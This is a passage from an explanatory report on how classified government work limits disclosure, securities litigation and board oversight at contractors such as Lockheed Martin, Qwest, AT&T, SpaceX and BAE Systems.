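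The share price fell by much more than the charges alone can explain. Lockheed had 235.4 million shares in January 2025, according to Lockheed Martin's *Form 10-K* (2025). The January fall of $46.24 a share therefore took nearly $11 billion off the company's value, over six times the classified losses. In October 2024, the company's value fell by almost $9 billion when it reported an $80 million charge. Some of the decline was surely a reaction to the other results Lockheed published on the same mornings. Investors may also have taken each charge as a sign that Lockheed's other cost estimates were too low. Breaking Defense reported that analysts on the July call repeatedly asked why they should trust the company's assessments.

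### What secrecy hid

Although the programs are classified, Lockheed discloses in its filings the amounts it booked, the structure of both contracts, and the cumulative losses on each. At the end of June 2026, $427 million of the $1.8 billion loss on the aircraft program and $1.1 billion of the $1.5 billion loss on the missile program were expected losses on work still to come. Lockheed also reports gains on classified work, including $80 million in the first half of 2025 when it completed another classified aircraft program.

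Secrecy hid much more about the causes. At first, Lockheed Martin (2025) blamed the $950 million loss on problems with design, integration and testing. Its 2026 quarterly report lists five causes, including worsening software performance, a new test plan and a rearranged schedule. Another is a set of design changes, some critical to safety, that followed "certain observed performance degradation and a discrete event". The event could have been a crash, a failed ground test or something less dramatic. To judge whether the largest losses were over, an investor would want to know what the event was and how many aircraft the customer still planned to buy.

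The Canadian helicopter program is a useful comparison because Lockheed can name it. Investors know the customer, the model and that Lockheed delivered the last aircraft in 2025. They also know that Lockheed is trying to renegotiate the contracts and that about $585 million of its assets depend partly on the outcome. Yet Lockheed recorded $570 million of the program's $670 million total loss, or 85 percent, in one quarter. The equivalent share for the classified aircraft is 53 percent. By this crude measure, the public program surprised investors more, so secrecy cannot be the only reason, and is perhaps not the main one, that Lockheed's losses came so suddenly.

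The missile program was less of a surprise. The government reimburses Lockheed's costs in the first phase, but it can order later phases at fixed prices. Lockheed had told investors, apparently as early as January 2024, that it expected to lose money on each of these options if exercised. Contractors sometimes accept such terms to win a program that could bring decades of production and maintenance. Whether this is sensible depends on how large the program will become, which investors have no way to find out. The same uncertainty affects money that Lockheed spends before it has a contract. These costs came to $1.9 billion across its classified, F-35, F-16 and helicopter work in June 2026, and whether Lockheed recovers those for the classified aircraft depends partly on whether the customer funds later phases.

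Secrecy may also have delayed news of the losses by excluding outside critics. Government auditors and the Pentagon's testing office regularly publish the faults of ordinary weapons programs. Boeing has lost more than $7 billion on the KC-46 refueling aircraft, but its investors could read about the defects in official reports for years. Lockheed's shareholders had no such reports on the classified aircraft and depended almost entirely on the company's own estimates, which are the main subject of the lawsuits.

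### The class action

Khan filed *Khan v. Lockheed Martin Corporation* in federal court in Manhattan on July 28, 2025, six days after the last of the stock's three falls. Bloomberg Government's *Lockheed Investor Sues After Classified Program Profit Hit* (2025) called that fall the steepest in a single day since October 2021. The suit is a proposed class action for everyone who bought Lockheed securities between January 23, 2024, and July 21, 2025. It accuses the company, its chief executive Jim Taiclet, its chief financial officer Evan Scott, and Scott's predecessor Jesus Malave of securities fraud under Rule 10b-5.

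Khan argues that Lockheed lacked effective controls over its profit estimates and effective procedures for reviewing difficult programs, and that it overstated its ability to deliver on cost and schedule. He does not claim that the company had calculated a loss and kept it out of the accounts. This framing is sensible for a case about secret work. Since *Macquarie*, investors cannot sue over pure silence in periodic reports, so Khan needed statements that the losses made misleading.

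Lockheed Martin wrote in its annual report for 2023 that the risks of its classified contracts "historically have not differed materially" from those of its other government contracts, and that its internal controls treated the two kinds consistently. It repeated both points in its report for 2025 but added that certain classified fixed-price contracts "carry higher performance risk". The addition makes the passage more honest and helps the plaintiffs a little, although a company can improve a warning after a loss without having lied beforehand. A court might read the 2023 sentence about risks as a fair description of the past and find the statement about controls too general to mislead anyone.

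SEC staff had already reviewed the 2023 report. They closed the review in an April 12 letter to Malave, reminding him that management remained responsible for the report's accuracy regardless of any staff action or inaction (SEC, 2024). Lockheed can cite the review as background, but the review gives the company no protection.

On October 24, 2025, Judge Margaret Garnett appointed Labaton Keller Sucharow lead counsel in the suit, according to the law firm's *Khan v. Lockheed Martin Corporation* (2025). The firm represents two pension funds for members of the Teamsters union. The plaintiffs amended the complaint on January 12, 2026, and Lockheed says it now covers statements about the F-35 as well as classified aircraft and missiles. The appointment appears to be the only significant ruling so far. Lockheed's report for the quarter ending June 28, 2026, mentions no decision on whether the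 case can proceed.

#### Lockheed's defense

A Lockheed spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that the company does not generally comment on legal matters. Lockheed has told investors in its filings that it does not expect the suits to have a material effect on its finances. Taiclet outlined a defense on the day of the July announcement, when he said that the program team had "discovered new insights in the quarter" that forced it to raise its cost estimate (Montalbano, 2025, *Lockheed takes $950M loss on classified program in second quarter*). If that is right, the loss became evident in the second quarter and Lockheed recorded it when the accounting rules required.

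Lockheed will probably also argue that a cost estimate is an opinion. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that an opinion is not false merely because it turns out wrong, though it can mislead if the speaker omits facts that undercut its basis. A 1995 statute also protects many forecasts that come with specific warnings. These are strong defenses for any company that builds things nobody has built before, whether or not the work is secret.

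### The suits on the company's behalf

Another shareholder, Jereth Camacho, sued in Maryland on September 11, 2025. *Camacho v. Taiclet* is a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf and in which any damages go to the company. Bloomberg Government's *Lockheed CEO Accused of Insider Trading in Investor Lawsuit* (2025) reported that Camacho accuses Lockheed's directors and executives of breaching their duties to the company, wasting its assets and sending shareholders misleading documents before votes on directors. He also alleges that they had Lockheed overpay by about $746.5 million for its own shares. A second, similar suit followed on May 18, 2026. Lockheed's filing mentions no ruling in either.

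Camacho has one advantage over Khan in that some claims about directors' duties do not require proof that anyone deceived investors. The main obstacle is that the board normally decides whether a company sues. Lockheed is a Maryland corporation, and Maryland courts rarely let a shareholder sue on the company's behalf without first asking the directors to act. Lockheed's board also has a committee for classified business, which could weaken any claim that the directors had no way to supervise the work.

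### Proving what executives knew

The class action must meet a higher standard, because the 1995 statute requires investors to state facts that support a "strong inference" of intent to deceive or recklessness. The Supreme Court has held that this inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. The plaintiffs must include these facts in the complaint, because the statute generally bars them from demanding a company's documents until a judge has refused to dismiss the suit. Investors usually get around this by interviewing former employees, but on a classified program the most useful ones risk prosecution if they reveal secrets, and many will prefer not to talk at all.

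Some of the best evidence so far comes from Lockheed's own statements. Taiclet spoke of insights from a single quarter, but the company's press release that day described problems whose "trends continued into 2025", and its later list of causes refers to software and integration problems observed "over a continued period". The plaintiffs can argue that executives knew of the trouble long before July. Lockheed can answer that it did know, which is why it booked losses in 2024, but that it learned only later how expensive the trouble would be. Both accounts fit the public record. Lockheed also said it had carried out a "comprehensive review" before the January charge, yet it needed another by the summer. The need for a second review so soon suggests poor estimating, but is not enough to show fraud.

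The executives' share sales are weaker evidence of advance knowledge than the headlines implied. According to Camacho, Taiclet sold 29,351 shares in February 2025 for $12.8 million, and Malave sold 8,935 for about $3.9 million. Taiclet received about $436 a share, and the price after the July announcement was $410.74, so selling early saved him roughly $750,000. Someone who had foreseen all the losses would have done far better to sell before January, when the shares were above $500. The sales could still support a claim that Taiclet knew about the July loss in particular.

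The share buybacks do not fit neatly with fraud either. They are central to Camacho's claim for damages, but executives who knew that the shares were overpriced would have had little reason to spend the company's money on them, unless they wanted to prop up the price. Lockheed spent $1.25 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025. *Lockheed Martin Corporation*, a notice seeking clients from the law firm Kahn Swick & Foti, puts the total for the whole period at nearly $5 billion. The firm also alleges that the board quietly changed its bonus formulas to protect executives from the expected losses. If documents show that the board did this before the losses were public, they would be much better evidence than the share sales, because pay records are dated and seldom classified.

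If a judge lets the class action proceed, the plaintiffs will mainly need to know when the program's cost forecasts rose, by how much, and who received them. They may not need to learn what the aircraft does. Lockheed could hand over forecasts with the program's name and technical details blacked out, if the government agreed that the remaining numbers were not secret. The government might refuse, because costs and dates can reveal how far a weapon has progressed. It can also use the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a private lawsuit. Sarah Abrams, who handles claims for an insurer of directors and officers, expects that secrecy will often take priority over disclosure. Contractors may also be unable to tell such insurers much about the risks they are covering.

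An earlier case gives some idea of what a suit might recover. JURIST's *Lockheed settles securities fraud suit for $19.5 million* (2013) describes a pension fund's claim that Lockheed had overstated the prospects of its information technology division in 2009. Abrams notes that the settlement was about 10 percent of the plaintiffs' best-case damages and that the court approved it partly because they might well have lost. The complaint relied on anonymous former employees, several of whom later disowned statements it attributed to them. Judge Jed Rakoff called some of them to testify and concluded that an investigator had led some to present guesses as facts and that others had probably retracted things they had really said. The witnesses were discussing ordinary commercial matters, not a classified program.

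## Telephone companies and the National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA), which relies heavily on telephone companies to intercept communications, was involved in two disputes concerning those companies and their investors. In the first, Joseph Nacchio, the chief executive of Qwest, wanted to use secret evidence to show that he had not cheated the people who bought his shares, whereas in the Lockheed suits it is the shareholders who may need such evidence, to prove that the company deceived them. A judge refused to let the jury hear Nacchio's evidence. Some years later, investors in AT&T and Verizon used a shareholder vote to try to find out what those companies did for the government.

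### Nacchio's share sales

In September 2000 Qwest forecast revenue of $21.3 billion to $21.7 billion for 2001. Two of its analysts thought the figure could be as low as $20.4 billion, according to *United States of America v. Joseph P. Nacchio* (2008), an opinion of the federal appeals court in Denver. Qwest had relied on long leases of its fiber-optic network, which customers paid for in full upfront. To meet the forecast, it needed to replace much of this one-time income with recurring revenue, such as monthly phone bills, by April 2001. On April 9 Nacchio learned that recurring revenue was 19 percent short. That month an executive told him that selling the remaining leases felt like "draining the pond", but the company's internal estimate for the year was still $21.5 billion.

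On April 24 Nacchio confirmed Qwest's long-term growth forecast to investors. He had repeatedly refused to tell them how much of the company's revenue was one-time. Between April 26 and May 15 he sold 1,255,000 shares at prices around $37 to $42. In September he cut the revenue forecast by $1 billion, and by September 21 the shares had lost 60 percent of their January value. The Nasdaq index fell 46 percent over the same period.

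He had an innocent explanation for the timing. He held 7.4 million options to buy Qwest shares at $5.50 each, which would expire in June 2003, and had announced in October 2000 that he would sell about a million shares a quarter. His lawyers, Mahoney, Ballenger and Seltzer, also argued in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that no executive had ever faced insider trading charges over internal estimates of future results. They put the possible shortfall at no more than 4.2 percent of the forecast. But he sold in those weeks at about four times his average rate from 1998 to 2000. In April 2007 a Denver jury convicted him on the 19 counts covering his sales in April and May, and acquitted him on those covering January to March.

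#### The secret contracts

Nacchio's other defense was that he expected secret government contracts, which made Qwest's prospects much better than outsiders realized. The trial judge excluded the classified evidence for this, but some of it became public in October 2007, when the judge released partly blacked-out court papers. According to a Rocky Mountain News report on the papers, quoted in the Denver magazine 5280, Nacchio had planned to show that he met officials at NSA headquarters on February 27, 2001, to discuss a $100 million project. The officials also raised another subject, which is blacked out throughout the papers. Nacchio believed that what they asked for was illegal and repeatedly refused it. That July, the agency gave the contract to other companies.

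Nacchio claimed that the agency was retaliating, but no court has tested this claim. The dates are consistent with retaliation, but also with the agency preferring another bidder. In 2006, the press reported that Qwest had refused to take part in the agency's collection of calling records. That makes it more believable that Nacchio turned down a request, though it doesn't explain why Qwest lost the contract.

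The contract also looks too small for Qwest to have met its forecast. Even if Qwest had earned the whole $100 million in 2001, that would have covered only about a ninth of the $900 million shortfall its analysts feared. Nacchio would have needed much larger secret contracts, and the blacked-out passages may describe such contracts.

### Disclose or abstain

In March 2008, a three-judge panel of the Tenth Circuit rejected Nacchio's secret-contracts defense without deciding whether any of it was true. The panel held that the evidence could not clear him even if it proved everything he said. Under a rule dating from the 1960s, a corporate insider who has material information must either disclose it or abstain from trading, so an insider who may not disclose it must abstain. The judges wrote that an insider breaks the law "in two respects, not none" by trading on the combined effect of two undisclosed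 facts.

In the best-known early case, insiders at a mining company bought shares before it announced a rich discovery of ore. Nacchio's position was more unusual because someone who knows secret good news has a reason not to sell. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, he argued that the good news made the bad news immaterial. Suppose the bad news would have lowered the price of a $40 share by $6 and news of the secret contracts would have raised it by $6. A buyer who paid $40 would have paid the same knowing both facts, so it is unclear what the buyer lost.

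The Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, objected that the ruling turned a fraud law into a crime that requires no guilty state of mind. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, a trade is indeed "on the basis of" inside information if the trader was merely aware of it. But prosecutors must also prove that the defendant acted willfully, so the objection goes too far. It is stronger against the panel's treatment of Nacchio's intent. He wanted to use the evidence to show that he had not meant to deceive anyone, and the judges discussed that argument only briefly.

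The rule also has a practical justification, which the panel did not give. If secret good news were a defense, executives could decide how much a secret contract was worth, and hardly anyone could check. When the contract went to someone else, as it did here, the buyers would bear the loss.

Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge in a criminal case decides before trial whether classified evidence is relevant. If it is, and the government will neither release it nor offer an adequate substitute, the judge can dismiss the charges. Because the panel found that Nacchio's evidence could not help him, prosecutors never had to choose between releasing it and risking the conviction.

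#### The rehearing and the sentence

The panel ordered a new trial for a different reason, which was that the trial judge had excluded an economist who would have testified for the defense. According to the ABA Journal's *En Banc Appeals Court Reinstates Conviction of Ex-Qwest CEO*, the full court disagreed by five votes to four in February 2009 and reinstated the conviction. The rehearing left the panel's ruling on the classified evidence in place. Nacchio's lawyers did not raise that ruling when they asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and the Court declined. The main authority on secret good news is therefore a few paragraphs by one appeals court, whose rulings bind federal courts in only six states.

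Nacchio was originally sentenced to six years in prison, a $19 million fine and forfeiture of about $52 million. The Tenth Circuit found fault with the sentence in *United States of America v. Joseph P. Nacchio* (2009). In June 2010 a new judge reduced the prison term to 70 months and the forfeiture by about $7.4 million, to $44.6 million (Brush, 2010, *Nacchio Sentence Reduced By 2 Months, $7.4M*). Most of the $7.4 million probably reflects what Nacchio paid for the shares, since exercising 1,255,000 options at $5.50 each costs $6.9 million. The fine stayed at $19 million (Fierce Network, *Qwest's Nacchio will serve out prison term*).

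### What the rule means for cleared staff

Employees who know a material secret about a classified program cannot lawfully disclose it, so they must not trade in their company's shares, whether the secret is good or bad news for the company. Rules 171 and 0-6 do not exempt them, because those rules cover only what a company files.

Many cleared employees can still trade, because most of what they know is not material. The shape of an antenna on a secret aircraft would not matter to a buyer of Lockheed shares, but news that the customer was about to cancel the aircraft probably would. At a smaller company, or an AI developer that depends on a few models, a larger share of the staff might know something material.

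Not trading can be expensive for people with options. Suppose an engineer has 10,000 options to buy shares at $20, the shares trade at $50, and the options expire in December. She would normally exercise them and sell the shares the same day, for a gain of $300,000 before tax. In November she learns at a secret briefing that a large program will end. She can usually exercise the options by paying the company $200,000, but she must keep the shares, and she owes tax on a $300,000 gain that she has not received in cash. If the shares have fallen to $30 by the time the news is public, her gain is $100,000. If she cannot raise the $200,000, she loses the options.

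Rule 10b5-1 offers a partial solution. An employee who knows no material secrets can adopt a written trading plan, and sales under the plan are then lawful even if the employee learns a secret later. Since 2023, directors and officers have had to wait at least 90 days between adopting a plan and the first trade, and other employees 30 days. This works well for someone about to join a classified program, but someone who has been in one for years may seldom be free of the material secrets that prevent adopting a plan.

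Qwest's general counsel had to confirm that an officer had no material inside information before approving the officer's trading plan. A company lawyer who has not been admitted to a secret program cannot make that judgment about its staff, who are not allowed to explain why their plans should be refused. A company could instead stop everyone in the program from trading, but a sudden ban would alert their colleagues that something important had happened. A safer rule would require everyone who joins such a program to adopt a trading plan beforehand and then trade only through it.

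Courts generally apply the same duty to a company that buys or sells its own shares. A company may be entitled to withhold news of a classified contract, but it takes a legal risk if it buys back shares while investors don't know about the contract.

### Shareholders ask about surveillance

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish secret NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor's employee. That November, investors filed proposals asking AT&T and Verizon to report twice a year on what kind of customer information they gave the US and foreign governments, and how often. The main sponsor at AT&T was New York State's $160.7 billion pension fund, according to the ACLU's *Investors Press AT&T and Verizon for Reports on Government Surveillance*.

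The investors used SEC Rule 14a-8, which requires a company to print a qualifying shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement so that all shareholders can vote on it. The company can leave out a proposal if, for example, carrying it out would break the law, it concerns ordinary business, or the company has already carried it out. A company that wanted to leave one out normally asked SEC staff to confirm that they would not recommend enforcement action.

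In a December 5 letter to the staff, AT&T said that information about helping with foreign intelligence surveillance was almost certainly classified, as CBS News reported from a copy obtained by the Associated Press. AT&T said it could therefore report only on its routine dealings with the police, which it called ordinary business. Fifteen days later, following Verizon, it announced that it would publish semiannual reports on law enforcement demands. In late January the government declassified some totals for national security demands, and AT&T included them in its first report on February 17, 2014. The sponsors withdrew their proposal before the staff had ruled on it. Verizon also published a report, according to *Advocacy Position* by As You Sow, a group that promotes shareholder proposals.

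The proposals probably helped persuade AT&T to publish the figures on law enforcement, which it could have done at any time. Google, Microsoft and other internet companies did more than the proposals to get the national security totals published. They had asked the secret surveillance court for permission to publish such numbers and then negotiated terms with the Justice Department.

#### The question about voluntary help

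In August 2015 the New York Times reported that AT&T had voluntarily given the NSA access to 60 million foreign emails a day. Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, then proposed a report on AT&T's policies for giving agencies more than the law required. The proposal excluded "proprietary or legally protected information".

AT&T's correspondence with the SEC includes an opinion from its law firm, Sidley Austin, that such a report would be a crime. Sidley reasoned that AT&T could not write the report in good faith without confirming or denying that it helped the NSA voluntarily, and that either answer would reveal classified information. Arjuna replied that AT&T had made much the same claim in December 2013, then announced its reports two weeks later. AT&T's position was stronger on this point, because its 2013 announcement covered only law enforcement and it published national security totals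 after the government declassified them. But Sidley's argument was much weaker for law enforcement and foreign agencies, which Arjuna had also asked about.

In February 2016 the SEC staff let AT&T leave the proposal out as ordinary business, without deciding who was right about secrecy. They said it concerned procedures for protecting customer information and did not "focus on a significant policy issue". This was a strange view, since Congress had passed a major law on the subject eight months earlier, but it was consistent with the staff's decisions to let AT&T leave out similar proposals in 2007 and 2008. In February 2014 the staff had also let AT&T exclude a differently worded privacy proposal as too vague.

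Zevin Asset Management, another investment firm, next tried to avoid the secrecy problem. It asked for a report on whether AT&T's work for American law enforcement matched the company's privacy policies, and its proposal expressly left out national security and anything unlawful to disclose. In January 2017 the SEC staff let AT&T exclude that proposal as ordinary business too, so it did not reach a vote.

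#### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 SEC staff announced that, for the coming season of annual meetings, they would stop answering most company requests to exclude shareholder proposals. Companies could decide for themselves, and a shareholder who disagreed would have to sue. Four of New York City's pension funds sued AT&T in February 2026 after it refused to print their proposal on publishing workforce data, according to CIO's *AT&T Agrees to Allow Shareholder Proposal Submitted by NYC Pension Funds*. AT&T then agreed to include the proposal (the New York City Comptroller's *NYC Pension Funds and AT&T Reach Settlement* calls this "a major win for investors"). The settlement set no precedent, and few shareholders can afford a lawsuit over one vote. But if a company excluded a proposal about secret work, a judge might have to decide whether the report requested in the proposal would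 be illegal, a question the staff never answered.

On September 16, 2026, the SEC went further and proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8. Its *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the agency's authority and has slowed the development of state law. Without the rule, state law and each company's governing documents would determine which proposals the company must print. In early December the proposal was still pending, and its opponents were lobbying Congress with talking points from McRitchie's *Lobby Day* (2026).

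Abolishing the shareholder proposal rule would deprive investors of a tool that rarely brought surveillance to a vote but sometimes gave them bargaining power. AT&T offered its 2013 report while a large pension fund's proposal was pending. Without the rule, the fund could still have written a letter or paid to solicit votes itself, but AT&T would have had less reason to settle before the annual meeting.

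### Reporting in bands

The national security totals that companies may publish are deliberately imprecise. They count national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand customer records without a judge's approval, and orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which can also cover the content of messages.

In a letter of January 27, 2014, which AT&T sent to the SEC, the Justice Department gave companies two ways to report the national security demands they received. They could give separate figures for each kind of demand in bands of 1,000, or one combined total in bands of 250. A company that received 620 national security letters, 90 FISA orders for content and 30 for other data in half a year could report 0–999 for each kind, or 500–749 in total. The USA FREEDOM Act, which Congress passed in June 2015, put both methods into law and added two more.

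| Method under the 2015 act | Width of band | What the company could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Separate figures twice a year, with the fullest breakdown | 1,000 | Letters 0–999, content orders 0–999, other orders 0–999 |
| Separate figures twice a year, with a simpler breakdown | 500 | Letters 500–999, content orders 0–499, other orders 0–499 |
| One total twice a year | 250 | 500–749 |
| One total once a year | 100 | 1,400–1,499 |

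Every lowest band starts at zero, so a company that has received no demands cannot use these methods to report that. Separate figures for FISA orders must be at least six months old. When a company receives its first order for a new product, it must leave that order out for 540 days, because a change in the figures could reveal that the government had begun collecting data from the product. The bands can show a large rise in demands, but they don't show whether the company helps voluntarily or what the government pays it, which is what Arjuna's investors wanted to know.

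In April 2014, Twitter gave the FBI a draft of a report it wanted to publish, which gave exact numbers of demands and said so where Twitter had received none of a certain kind. The FBI replied that the figures were classified, and Twitter, then a listed company, sued in October. The government treated the count as its own secret, even though the demands were in Twitter's files. A trial judge ruled for the government in 2020 after reading a classified statement that Twitter's lawyers could not see.

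The federal appeals court for the western states upheld that decision in *Twitter v. Garland* in March 2023. It applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a restriction on speech, which requires the restriction to be narrow and have a compelling reason. It held that the government had met the test because foreign adversaries could use exact figures over several years to learn which services the government watched and which were safer to use. The reasoning is plausible, but outsiders cannot tell how strong the evidence was because the judges also relied on secret material. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024, almost ten years after Twitter wrote its draft.

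### The state secrets privilege

The Supreme Court recognized the government's privilege to keep state secrets out of private lawsuits in 1953, in a case about three civilians who died in the crash of an Air Force bomber. Their widows wanted the accident report, and the Court let the Air Force withhold it. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little that looked secret.

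Only the government can claim the state secrets privilege, and the head of the responsible department must claim it formally after personally considering the matter. If the judge accepts the claim, neither side can use the evidence. The case continues if the remaining evidence is enough, but the court dismisses it if the plaintiff cannot prove their case without the secret, if the defendant would need the secret for a valid defense, or if a trial would be too likely to expose the secret.

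Customers sued AT&T and other telephone companies in more than 40 cases over their alleged help with surveillance. In July 2006 Vaughn Walker, a federal judge in San Francisco, refused to dismiss a suit against AT&T about the content of communications, because AT&T and the government had already said so much publicly that the general subject was no longer secret. Five days later Matthew Kennelly, a federal judge in Chicago, dismissed a suit against AT&T about calling records. The state secrets privilege prevented the customers from showing that AT&T had handed over their records, which they had to show in order to sue. In 2008 Congress granted the companies immunity for past help that the government had authorized, and Walker dismissed the San Francisco case the next year.

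The privilege could affect a shareholder suit in similar ways. Suppose investors accuse a company of hiding the cancellation of a classified contract. If the government withholds the cancellation letter, the investors may still be able to prove their case from unclassified revenue forecasts. But if the company's defense is that the agency had secretly promised it a replacement contract, a judge who considered that defense valid might dismiss the whole suit because the company could not defend itself fairly. Secret good news could therefore protect a company in a civil suit, although it did not help Nacchio in his criminal trial.

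## Directors who may not see their own company's classified work

Shareholders who cannot find out what a company does in secret depend on its directors to oversee that work, but often most of the directors cannot find out either.

In an early case from late 1942, the US Army asked DuPont, a chemical company, to design, build and run the plutonium plant for the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to develop an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who led the project, described the board's vote in his 1962 memoir *Now It Can Be Told*, in a passage quoted by Isegoria's blog post *It had taken them many years to get nylon into mass production* (2025). As the directors came in, the company asked them not to look at the papers lying face down on the table. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, told them that the executive committee wanted to accept a government contract in an unexplored field.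 He said the work would strain the company to the utmost and that, under some conditions, the hazards could come close to destroying the company.

Carpenter told the directors that anyone who wished could read the papers before voting. According to Groves, none of them did so then or later, although all were large shareholders. He called this "a true display of real patriotism". Groves was not a DuPont director and published the story 20 years later, so it may be embellished.

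The vote was less reckless than it sounds. Groves had already explained the military purpose to the executive committee, whose members had objected that even nylon, a much simpler process, took years to get into mass production. The government also took responsibility for any damages. Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example* (2025) quotes Groves's explanation that the hazards were unpredictable and that secrecy made normal insurance impossible.

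A modern court might still fault DuPont's directors. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, grossly negligent for approving its sale after a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. Directors must inform themselves of all material information reasonably available to them, and DuPont's directors had that information on the table in front of them. Many directors of today's contractors would be willing to read the papers, but the government does not let them.

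### Clearing some directors and excluding the rest

The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) contains the current rules for contractors. The Pentagon's security agency uses them to oversee about 12,500 companies, divisions and branch offices. A company needs a facility clearance to be eligible for classified work, and a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company for one.

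The senior management official, the security officer, and the official in charge of detecting insider threats must each hold a personal clearance at the same level as the company's. The senior management official has ultimate authority over the facility's operations, must stay fully informed about the classified ones, and cannot delegate accountability for them.

Under the current text in the eCFR, the responsible agency can require other directors, officers and majority owners to obtain clearances, or it can let the board exclude them from classified information by a formal resolution. The agency has the same choice for anyone with indirect authority over management, which could include the trustees who elect some of Anthropic's directors.

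The resolution must affirm that the person "will not require, will not have, and can be effectively and formally excluded from" classified information. It must also affirm that their position does not enable them to harm the company's policies or practices on classified contracts. This second statement is hard to reconcile with a director's job, because a board can replace executives, refuse to fund a project and decide which contracts to bid for, and can harm a classified contract by using those powers badly. The statement is believable when a board of eleven excludes one member, who can do little alone, but much less so when it excludes eight.

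A company can pass a resolution that excludes a director with a Secret clearance only from Top Secret work. It can also exclude a new chief executive while the government investigates them for a clearance, provided a cleared employee can carry out the chief executive's security duties. Even a fully cleared director needs separate permission to enter a special access program.

Excluded directors can still learn whether the company guards its secrets properly, because the senior management official must certify each year that the company has inspected its own security and briefed its other key officials on the results. The rule does not entitle these directors to learn whether the company is losing money on its classified work.

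### Elon Musk's access at SpaceX

A chief executive can also lack access to much of a company's secret work. In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX's lawyers had advised its executives not to seek a higher clearance for Elon Musk. He would have had to answer questions about his contacts with foreign nationals and his drug use, according to the Journal's account in Political Wire's *Why Elon Musk Doesn’t Have Top Security Clearance* (2024).

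Musk had a Top Secret clearance, but he lacked the further permissions needed for special access programs and for information about intelligence sources and methods, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Denied Access to SpaceX’s Biggest Government Secrets*. Fox Business' *Why Elon Musk doesn't have access to all of SpaceX's top secret work* reported that he could not enter the facilities where SpaceX did its classified work and often did not know what classified cargo its rockets carried. Futurism noted that about 400 of his employees had permissions he lacked. All these details come from the Journal's unnamed sources and describe the situation in late 2024.

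The arrangement does not necessarily break the Pentagon's rules. Musk's Top Secret clearance would be high enough for any facility clearance. If he was the senior management official for the classified facilities, he could hardly have stayed fully informed, as the rules require, about work he was not allowed to see. But SpaceX may have given that role to someone else.

The lawyers apparently preferred to leave the chief executive ill-informed than to face an investigation that might go badly. That reported reason should worry investors more than the lack of access itself. Directors who disagreed could have done little, because Musk controls most of SpaceX's votes.

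A chief executive's certification of a listed company's reports covers only what they know, so a lack of access to classified work does not make it false. But the chief executive must also take responsibility for the company's disclosure controls. Someone in Musk's position can honestly do so only if cleared employees can tell them the financial consequences of secret work without describing the work.

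### Foreign owners and BAE Systems

The rules are stricter when a foreign company or government has power over a contractor. The Department of Defense can choose among several arrangements, depending on how much power the foreign owner has.

| Arrangement | Position of the foreign owner | What happens on the contractor's board |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too few votes to elect a director | The board certifies each year that the owner is effectively shut out of classified information |
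| Security control agreement | May have a seat on the board but does not control the company | At least one cleared US citizen joins as an outside director |
| Special security agreement | Controls the company | The owner keeps seats on the board but may not have a majority |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | Controls the company | Cleared US citizens join the board and vote the owner's shares |

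Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner receives the profits but gives up nearly all influence. It can keep a veto over a few decisions, such as a merger, the sale of most of the assets or a bankruptcy filing. In return, the contractor can compete for any classified work. A special security agreement lets the owner keep some say in the business, but before the contractor can receive Top Secret or other especially sensitive information, the government may have to decide that sharing it serves the national interest. In 2018, Congress removed this step for certain companies whose owners are in closely allied countries, including Britain.

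The outside directors must be cleared US citizens who live in the country and have had no previous involvement with the contractor or its owner. They and the board's cleared executives form a government security committee, which meets the government at least once a year. Its chair also sends the government an annual report that must describe every breach of the agreement, even accidental ones, but shareholders receive no comparable report.

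BAE Systems, a British defense company listed in London, owns a large American contractor under a special security agreement. In *BAE's Mike Turner*, a speech in Washington, the company's chief executive said that he and his British colleagues could see how much money the American unit made, but that much of its technology and many of its products and programs were hidden from them (Turner, 2006). The unit then had sales of about $10 billion a year, roughly a third of the group's total. Turner compared running the two sides of the company to operating in "parallel universes" and said they were duplicating each other's research.

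The agreement is still in force, according to BAE Systems' *United States Suppliers*. British rules make the separation harder to avoid, because the UK government holds a special share that requires most of the parent's directors to be British. BAE Systems' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists six British directors, four Americans and an Australian. According to the report, the chief executive is also responsible for promptly telling the board about anything that could materially affect performance. He can do this for the American unit only if the people who run it tell him the financial effects of problems they are not allowed to explain. The unit's chief executive, Tom Arseneault, sits on the parent's board, which helps.

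The American unit's outside directors often come from the agencies that buy its products. Turner named Ken Minihan, a former head of the NSA, and BAE Systems' *Outside Directors* lists Betty Sapp, who ran the National Reconnaissance Office, the spy satellite agency, until 2019. They understand secret programs and know how to protect them. But the rules require only that they be independent of the foreign owner. A former agency head might be slow to conclude that a program the agency favors is a bad investment for BAE's shareholders.

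The agreements have not always protected secrets well either. GAO's *Defense Industrial Security*, a 1996 review by Congress's audit office, examined 14 foreign-owned contractors and found that the agreements at most of them left some risk of foreign control or unauthorized access to classified information.

### Committees for classified business

American-owned contractors also concentrate oversight in a few cleared directors. Lockheed Martin has a committee for this, with four members in October 2026. Its chair, Heather Wilson, is a former secretary of the Air Force, and John Aquilino is a retired admiral. The other two members, John Donovan and Patricia Yarrington, were senior executives at AT&T and Chevron.

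Lockheed Martin's *Classified Business and Security Committee Charter* (2026) requires every member to have a suitable clearance and be independent of management, and at least one member to sit on the audit committee as well. The committee reviews the strategy, operations and finances of the classified business. It can investigate anything within its remit and must meet at least twice a year, including time without management present. It must also review problems on important classified programs that create "material financial risk exposures", a description that fits the $3.3 billion of losses on the secret aircraft and missile.

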